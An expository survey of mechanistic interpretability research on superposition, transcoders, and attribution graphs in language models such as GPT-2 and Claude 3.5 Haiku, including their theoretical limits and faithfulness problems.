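If every neuron in an MLP layer performed one computation, a complete description of the layer would need one entry per neuron, or 3,072 entries for a layer of GPT-2 small. Under superposition it could need far more, depending on how many computations can share the neurons before they interfere too much to give usable results. Theorists have found fairly tight limits on that number for simplified networks, but there is much less evidence on how close trained language models come to those limits.

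### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into a vector with fewer entries than the list, and then to recover the list. If x is the list, W a matrix and b a list of constants, then

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the short vector, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

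In one experiment, a network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A simpler case with three features and two dimensions shows why rarity matters. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The three feature directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of h with its direction and apply ReLU.

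| Features on | Readings | After ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, packing all three into two dimensions gives an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing p for the third gives an average error of p(1 − p). When features are on 5% of the time, packing gives an error of 0.004, against 0.048 for dropping one. When they are on half the time, packing gives 0.56 and dropping one gives 0.25. The two errors are equal when p is one third.

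### Why packing is cheap in high dimensions

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, whereas two dimensions have room for only a few that are far apart. For example, a vector whose 4,096 entries are each +1/64 or −1/64 has length 1. If the signs are random, the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of 4,096 terms, each +1/4,096 or −1/4,096. Most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of what remains is √4,096/4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) give an explicit recipe for such vectors in d dimensions that guarantees an overlap of at most 2/√d + 1/d for every pair, which is about 0.03 when d is 4,096.

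These small overlaps add up when many features are active. With k features active at strength 1 in d dimensions, a reading of any one feature picks up noise of about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. For 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.11. If the network treats any reading above 0.5 as "on", an inactive feature would need noise of 4.5 standard deviations to be falsely detected, which happens about three times in a million. A model with a million features would therefore make about three false detections on each input. With 8,192 dimensions, the noise falls to 0.08 and the model would make one false detection in about 13,000 inputs. A modest increase in width therefore lets a vector store many more features.

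### Sharing neurons as well as dimensions

Storing features is only useful if the network can compute with them. Li and colleagues calculated how wide a vector must be for a threshold unit to compute the logical AND of any two stored features, which is whether both are on. For a million features with 50 active, their formulas give a width of roughly 9,300 to 14,200, depending on how well one sets the thresholds and how strictly one counts errors. But in this calculation each AND has its own threshold unit, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs. The calculation therefore measures how much the vector can support and doesn't save any neurons.

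Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that ANDs can share neurons too. The obvious method uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of features, much like the neuron for "a number in a French text". For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it activates whenever at least two features in its subset are on. The average of all the neurons that read both A and B then shows whether both are on.

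Suppose ten neurons read both A and B. If only A and B are on, each neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If A and an unrelated feature C are on and B is off, most of the ten output 0, but one might also read C and output 1, which would make the average 0.1 instead of 0. The error stays small as long as few features are on at once and few neurons read any particular set of three.

The theorem covers inputs where at most s of m features are on, with s fixed. For large m, a layer can represent all the pairwise ANDs to within an error of ε using a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the input features are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √m/ε². A further theorem shows that a random, untrained layer also represents all the ANDs in this sense if it is wide enough.

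Small errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which push readings back towards 0 or 1. A deep network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide. This works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse.

These results hold for very large numbers of features and leave out constants that can matter a lot. In the proof of the first theorem, the number of neurons is proportional to log⁸ m. For 1,000 features, log⁸ m is about 5 million, ten times what the obvious method needs, even before dividing by ε². A better proof might lower this number, but the theorem doesn't show that the technique reduces the number of neurons needed for 1,000 features.

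### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first upper limit on how much a network can compute in superposition. Their main problem is to choose weights for a network that computes a given ordered list of m′ ANDs, each taking two of m features as inputs.

The proof counts the possible lists. Different lists need different weights, and b bits can encode at most 2ᵇ settings of the weights. A layout that can handle every possible list therefore needs at least log₂(number of lists) bits of weights for almost all of them. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, so each entry on the list takes about 39 bits, and a list of a million ANDs takes about 39 million bits. The requirement grows as m′ log m′. This bound holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the neurons. Adler and Shavit extended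 it to networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs.

A layer with n neurons reading n inputs has n² weights. Adler and Shavit showed that if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, a network with a fixed number of such layers can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They also built a network that comes close to this limit. When at most two features are on, it computes any list of m′ ANDs without error, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. For features that appear in only a few ANDs, it gives each AND a random set of neurons, sends both inputs to that set, subtracts 1 and averages the result. Later layers remove the noise from overlapping sets.

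The table sets the unspecified constants to 1, so its sizes are meaningful only as orders of magnitude.

| Width n | One feature per neuron | Construction of Hänni and colleagues, n^1.5 | Ceiling of Adler and Shavit, n²/log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 21,000 | 62,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,000 | 1.4 million |
| 12,288 | 12,288 | 1.4 million | 11 million |

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference between the last two columns to how the constructions handle noise. Hänni and colleagues keep features approximately readable by linear maps throughout, whereas Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage.

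The near-optimal construction depends heavily on very few features being active at once. Allowing v active features instead of two multiplies its size by about v · 2ᵛ · log m. For 50 active features, v · 2ᵛ alone is about 56 quadrillion. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues scale much better, since their width grows with the square of the number of active features. The ceiling still holds when more features are active, because a network that must handle many active features must also handle two. Adler and Shavit also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the continuous values that real models use.

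The ceiling applies to arbitrary lists of pairs, so it doesn't contradict the result of Hänni and colleagues, who compute every possible AND with very few neurons. Only one list contains every pair, so their weights don't have to specify which pairs to include, and the readout for each pair lies outside the network.

### Fitting 64 circuits into one network

A real mechanism probably takes several steps. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a way to fit many small multi-layer networks into one larger network without error, provided that only one of them runs at a time.

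For example, we can take 64 circuits, each four neurons wide. We divide the neurons in each layer of the large network into eight blocks of four and name each circuit after one of the 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of blocks. Circuit (3, 5) runs as follows.

1. The input places the data in block 3, along with a label for the pair (3, 5).
2. The weights from block 3 to block 5 hold the circuit's first layer. Block 3 has weights to the other blocks too, which belong to other circuits, but the label gives every block except 5 a large negative input that silences it.
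3. The weights from block 5 back to block 3 hold the circuit's second layer, and this time the label silences every block except 3. The data moves back and forth until the circuit finishes.

The label uses eight neurons to mark one block and three more to encode the other in binary, bringing the layer to 43 neurons. Running the 64 circuits side by side would take 256 neurons. Gibson's method also needs extra layers to load and unload the data. In any one layer, eight unrelated circuits share each neuron in the blocks, so a researcher who looked only at what activates the neuron would call it polysemantic.

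The method needs fewer neurons but no fewer weights. Each circuit has 4 × 4 = 16 weights per layer, so 64 circuits have 1,024. The 32 neurons in the blocks also have 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights to the next layer's blocks. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) had reached the same limit with a different construction and described it as "no superposition in parameter space". The limit is one argument for splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

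Noise returns when several circuits run at once. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected errors in the earlier calculation and found that a network of width D can hold roughly D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d if at most z run at once. With D = 4,096, d = 4 and z = 10, that is about 10,000 circuits. Most of the noise comes from active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which then disturb the active circuits in the next layer. This noise first appears in the second layer, so experiments with one-layer toy models miss the hardest part of the problem.

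### Interference weights in a trained model

Packing also makes weights harder to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a transformer on ordinary text and code, with one attention layer, one MLP layer, 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

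Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to imitate the layer using more readable features. They then multiplied matrices to get a table of the direct effect of every token or feature on every other feature and on the output. The table has about 331 million entries, which they call virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues had made similar tables for attention-only models in 2021.

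The model can't set these entries independently. The table of direct effects from input tokens to output tokens alone has 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), but it comes from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million weights. Changing one entry therefore changes others, and an entry may be large only as a side effect of making a useful entry large. Turner, Wu and Batson count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they measured interference in two ways.

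- Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens.
- Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

In one example, the model correctly finishes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN", however, supports "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts the one for "E" second.

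The largest weights were sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were on pieces of Chinese characters. A feature that activates on line breaks in code got its largest positive direct inputs from the position in the text, but other position inputs, arriving through attention, almost exactly cancelled them. The important weights were negative ones, which stop the feature from activating on other blank space. A researcher who read only the largest positive weights would have wrongly concluded that this feature tracks position.

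Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million weights, roughly 17 times as many as the model itself has. When the researchers cut the table down to about the size of the original model, its performance suffered badly. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half were helpful on average, so a better filter might not remove many more. But the researchers estimated that just 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%.

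They suspect that the tokens and features they used are the wrong units, and that the same model would look sparser in different units. Several of their transcoder's features were still polysemantic. But they also found interference in the direct path from tokens to output, which doesn't involve the transcoder, and in the weights that pass through attention. Interference is therefore a problem for reading attention weights as well as MLP weights.

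### How long a complete description would be

The counting argument applies to explanations as well as to networks. An explanation that lets someone predict every output of an arbitrary list of ANDs must encode the list, so it needs as many bits as the list does. If a layer used its full capacity on arbitrary computations, no complete explanation of it could be much shorter than the layer's weights.

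If each weight stores 4 bits and each AND takes 40 bits, there is room for one AND per ten weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 114.71 billion MLP weights, which would be enough for about 11 billion ANDs. Reading them at one per second would take a person more than 350 years. A computer could easily store and search the list, but somebody would still have to extract and check it.

A regular set of computations can have a much shorter description than an arbitrary one. "All pairs of these features" takes a few words however many pairs there are, while listing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes 1,500 entries. Language models presumably contain both kinds of computation. Researchers could fully explain the regular part and describe the rest as a lookup table, as Nanda and colleagues proposed for the athletes. That would fall short of structural coverage, but it might predict much of the model's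 behaviour on new inputs. The size of the arbitrary part matters more for this purpose than the total capacity, and none of the theorems establishes its size.

### Whether trained models use the capacity

A network that could pack many computations into the same neurons may not do so. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would make this packing useful. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real models are sparse at all. Some researchers, including Cammarata, now argue that trained networks are not packed this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

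In toy models, how much computation shares the same neurons depends on details of training. An early model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) concluded that it probably did not, because its advantage came from a connection that mixed the inputs into the target outputs. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection and trained the network to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, with about two active at a time.

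When trained with the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the functions perfectly and did not learn the other 50. When the researchers used the fourth power of the error instead, which gives large errors more weight, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron was activated by 10 to 12 inputs. To test this account, the researchers took the activation values produced by one input and placed them on the neurons belonging to another. The network then gave the output for that other input every time.

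This shows that ordinary training can find solutions that compute in superposition, but can also miss them when they are available. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is neither of these losses, so the result doesn't settle whether their training finds such solutions. The packed network also had a short explanation. A network built from three numbers and a table of which neurons belong to which input had a loss within 13% of the trained network's, and a table designed by hand worked equally well. But all 100 functions were identical, which made this a favourable case for finding a short explanation.

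Trained networks may also pack computations in ways the theory doesn't describe. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in the theoretical constructions. A method that looks for small groups of neurons would miss these circuits.

Much of the evidence cited for heavy packing is weak. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because a network can compute the product xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, using neurons that respond to both x and y, without storing more features than it has dimensions. Detecting millions of properties in a layer with a simple linear readout doesn't prove it either. Hänni and colleagues showed that even a random layer makes a huge number of ANDs readable, and a model may never use most of them. In GPT-2 small, small changes to the activations barely affect the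 output, which they regarded as weak evidence of error correction. The interference study is stronger evidence, since it shows that harmful side effects of a narrow residual stream remain in a trained model, but it concerns the connections between units and not how many computations each neuron contributes to.

To show that a language model uses this capacity, researchers would need to find many more distinct computations in an MLP layer than it has neurons, and show that removing each one harms the model's performance in a different way. The swap test that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used would be a good template. Those who think computations in trained networks mostly don't share neurons would need to describe a layer with about one job per neuron, build a substitute layer from that description and show that the model still predicts text almost as well, because readable labels on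 most of the neurons wouldn't be enough.

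## Replacement features for MLP layers, with attention held fixed

Researchers who think neurons are the wrong units to study can train a second network to imitate an MLP layer using far more units, then interpret those units instead of the neurons. By 2025 this approach had revealed some of the steps by which a commercial language model answers a question, which hand analysis had achieved only in much smaller models. However, it doesn't explain the attention patterns, which it takes directly from the original model.

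### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE converts an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z, and then converts the list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(Rx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each feature has a row of R, its encoder vector, which determines what activates it. It also has a column of D, its decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to minimise

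‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total strength of the features, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. (OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had no such penalty and simply kept the k strongest features.)

A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but x is now the input to an MLP layer, and training compares the result with the layer's output:

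‖(Dz + c) − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates the step from one point to the next. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky and Chlenski showed why this difference matters for tracing a computation.

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The effect passes through thousands of the layer's neurons. How each neuron responds to a small change depends on whether it is already active, which depends on the rest of the input, so the measured effect holds only for that input. Dunefsky and Chlenski give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one text may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether it always does or whether English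 surnames would do the same.

With a transcoder, the nonlinear step happens inside the feature. What one feature writes reaches a later feature at the same position by simple addition to the residual stream, so the contribution of feature i to feature j is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · rⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the first and rⱼ the encoder vector of the second. The strength zᵢ changes from text to text, but the number in brackets comes from the weights alone and never changes. Putting token vectors in place of dᵢ gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token activates a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and Chlenski could tell that it responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones, without looking at any text.

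This gain does not seem to make the features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million weights, 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features showed a clear pattern. In three models with up to 1.4 billion weights, a transcoder substituted into a single layer did at least as well as an SAE at the same sparsity.

### Features that write to many layers

A separate transcoder for each layer finds many near-copies of the same feature, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this at Anthropic by using a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones, with a different decoder vector for each. If a(k) stands for the strengths of the features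 that read at layer k, then

a(k) = JumpReLU(R(k) x(k))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here ŷ(l) is the substitute for the output of MLP layer l. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. All the layers train together. The loss adds up their squared errors, plus a penalty for every feature:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

In this formula, ‖dᵢ‖ is the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features and hardly grows when a strong feature gets stronger.

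For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used single-layer transcoders and found a path through seven Copenhagen features, one after another. When they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the only Copenhagen features were in layer 1, and these wrote directly to the later layers.

They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. They estimated that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers can follow the rest of the procedure with single-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, instead of a CLT.

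### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how the features active on a prompt combine to produce the next token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in five steps.

1. They replace every MLP layer with the CLT's features.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record all its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation, and treat these numbers as constants from then on.
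3. At each layer and position, they subtract the CLT's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. These constants are the error terms.
4. They calculate the edges. An edge's value is the source's activation times a weight, which sums up every linear path from source to target, whether along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. Sources can be features, tokens or error terms, and targets can be features or possible next tokens.
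5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

After the third step, the substitute model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because the error terms would produce an exact match even if the CLT always output zero. A harder test stops after the first step and lets attention change. In that test, the substitute for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in about 50% of cases. Barez and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of how far the substitute falls short, though the test left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer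 Activations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a vision model, which worked almost normally with CLT features in its last few MLP layers but got worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the edges add up. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The target feature is at the last word, promotes "Austin" and has a threshold of 1.

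| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature at "Dallas", through one attention head | 3.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" feature at the last word | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

In the first row, 0.8 is the head's frozen attention weight on "Dallas", and 0.5 comes from the head's OV circuit and the vectors of the two features. The total exceeds the threshold, so the target's activation is 2.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the activation would be 1.3. Without either feature, the remaining 0.5 would be too little to activate the target.

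The error term supplies 20% of the target's input, and nobody can say what it represents. Errors further back also reduce how much of the input can be explained. Suppose 90% of the input to the "Texas" feature and 50% of the input to the "say a capital" feature trace back to the prompt, and the rest comes from errors. The share of the target's input that traces all the way back to the prompt is then 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5, or about 0.59. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this share for the output of the whole graph and call it the replacement score. Their completeness score is more lenient because it averages the share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from errors, ignoring errors further back. In one graph of the 18-layer model, the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. Their direct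 inputs were almost as well explained, but their paths were longer, so errors could enter at more points.

Pruning also lowers these scores, because everything removed counts as an error. Ameisen and colleagues tried several settings on a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
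| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups. The method doesn't always work, but when it does, practiced researchers can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

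### The price of frozen attention

The Dallas example took the attention weight of 0.8 as given. If the head had put only 0.2 on "Dallas", the "Texas" feature would have contributed 0.3 instead of 1.2, and the graph doesn't explain why the weight was 0.8. The original model calculates that weight from features at both positions. Letting it vary would mean multiplying features together as well as adding them, so a feature's input would no longer split into separate contributions. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights to keep the sums simple, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021.

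On some prompts, holding attention fixed removes the most important part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and its graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the output. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that mention because the word before it was "Aunt". Analysis of induction heads by hand had already explained this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backward here.

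Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers (A), (B) and (C). The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that activate on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial, but they could only guess how attention uses these features. They found many other cases where frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and later work has tried to add the missing attention computation.

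In the early studies of 2021, researchers could explain why a head attended to a word but had to leave out the MLP layers. This line of work has the opposite gap, since these graphs break the MLP layers down into readable steps but don't show why any head attends where it does.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example was the Dallas prompt, which the model completes with "Austin". They asked whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which, together with features for saying a capital, promoted "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin".

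A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a direct route from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento.

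Other results of these interventions are weaker evidence. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not see effects that pass through attention. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In one acronym example, suppressing a group that contained a single feature had a clear effect only at minus five times its normal value. They also tried the interventions over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. The method almost guarantees that changing one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the prediction and the intervention use the same vectors. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's answer.

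Researchers can check arithmetic features more closely than most, because they can test each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the total. Together these give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. By testing all the sums, the researchers also found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't test a feature for something like refusing a request on every possible input, so errors of this kind would be harder to find there.

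Factual recall, which Nanda and colleagues had been unable to explain, is still only partly understood. In the 18-layer model, the graph for Michael Jordan's sport had one route from the name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. The step that recognises the name was a collection of different features. Some responded to "Michael", others to celebrities in general, and one responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Grouping these features under a single label makes the diagram readable but doesn't provide a general rule for how the model looks up the fact.

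The error terms were large. The biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 88 features and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Errors are worst on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

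Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean the method explains a quarter of the model's behaviour on ordinary text. It is still one of the more useful figures in this literature, because most papers report only their successes.

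The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though the model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being off. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", since a single graph would not have shown them which inactive features to examine.

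Several groups have since repeated the work on open models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that these graphs were generally sensible but had uninterpretable parts and missing pieces, and that error terms often blocked the important paths. They also point out that a graph records one run of the model, not a general algorithm. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs split this method into a table of separate cases.

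### Whether the substitute works the same way

A substitute can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very simple case. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these same pairs. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The original network did nothing special with this input, but the transcoder gained a feature that activated on it and produced the whole output by itself. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, and the output is still correct.

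The new feature gives the wrong output as soon as the input changes slightly. Suppose it adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1). An explanation based on this feature would imply that the first number affects the other two outputs, which it doesn't in the original.

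Olah's proposed remedy, known as Jacobian matching, uses this difference. Training also penalises any mismatch in how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, but some others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this work as preliminary. In a real model with superposition, an exact match might not be desirable, because some of the original's responses are interference that an explanation doesn't need to reproduce.

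Single-layer transcoders have limited room for error because they have to produce the right output after every step. In a CLT, however, a feature that reads at the first layer can write directly to the tenth and skip whatever the model computed in between. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, so the feature is penalized much less than nine separate ones would be. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour with a sum of single-step circuits.

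Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk in their Copenhagen example. With single-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, CLT graphs are so readable partly because they leave out real steps.

The interventions only partly answer this objection. Replacing Texas with California shows that a step in the graph exists in the model, but testing the steps in a graph can't reveal a missing one. On 20 prompts with the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also disturbed the original model and the substitute in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of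 about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew with every further layer, so the graphs are more reliable about what happens over a few layers than about long chains. Bushnaq and colleagues try to stay closer to the original mechanism in a different way, by splitting the model's own weights into pieces.

### Features that split as the dictionary grows

Making a CLT larger reduces its reconstruction error but also makes its features narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger the CLT, the fewer of these prompts each feature tended to respond to. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. For example, a feature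 for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

Splitting makes explanations longer and hides what different prompts have in common, since the same mechanism may appear as different features each time. The individual features may still be real, because the model may say "during" in several distinct kinds of context. Grouping features by hand reduces these problems, but it is slow and depends on the researcher's judgement. Some researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels, containing both general and specific features. With current methods, greater accuracy requires more features, which makes it harder to keep an explanation short enough to use.

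### Random networks and missing controls

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should find few in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Both were far higher than the scores for a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which were near chance.

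Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and there the scores did distinguish the trained model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. They offer two possible reasons why random networks score so well but don't decide between them. A random network may pass on structure already in its input, or it may amplify that structure or create some of its own. In the first case, if the network receives a distinct vector for the word "river", some direction in its later layers could respond to "river", and it would be accurate to describe the direction that way.

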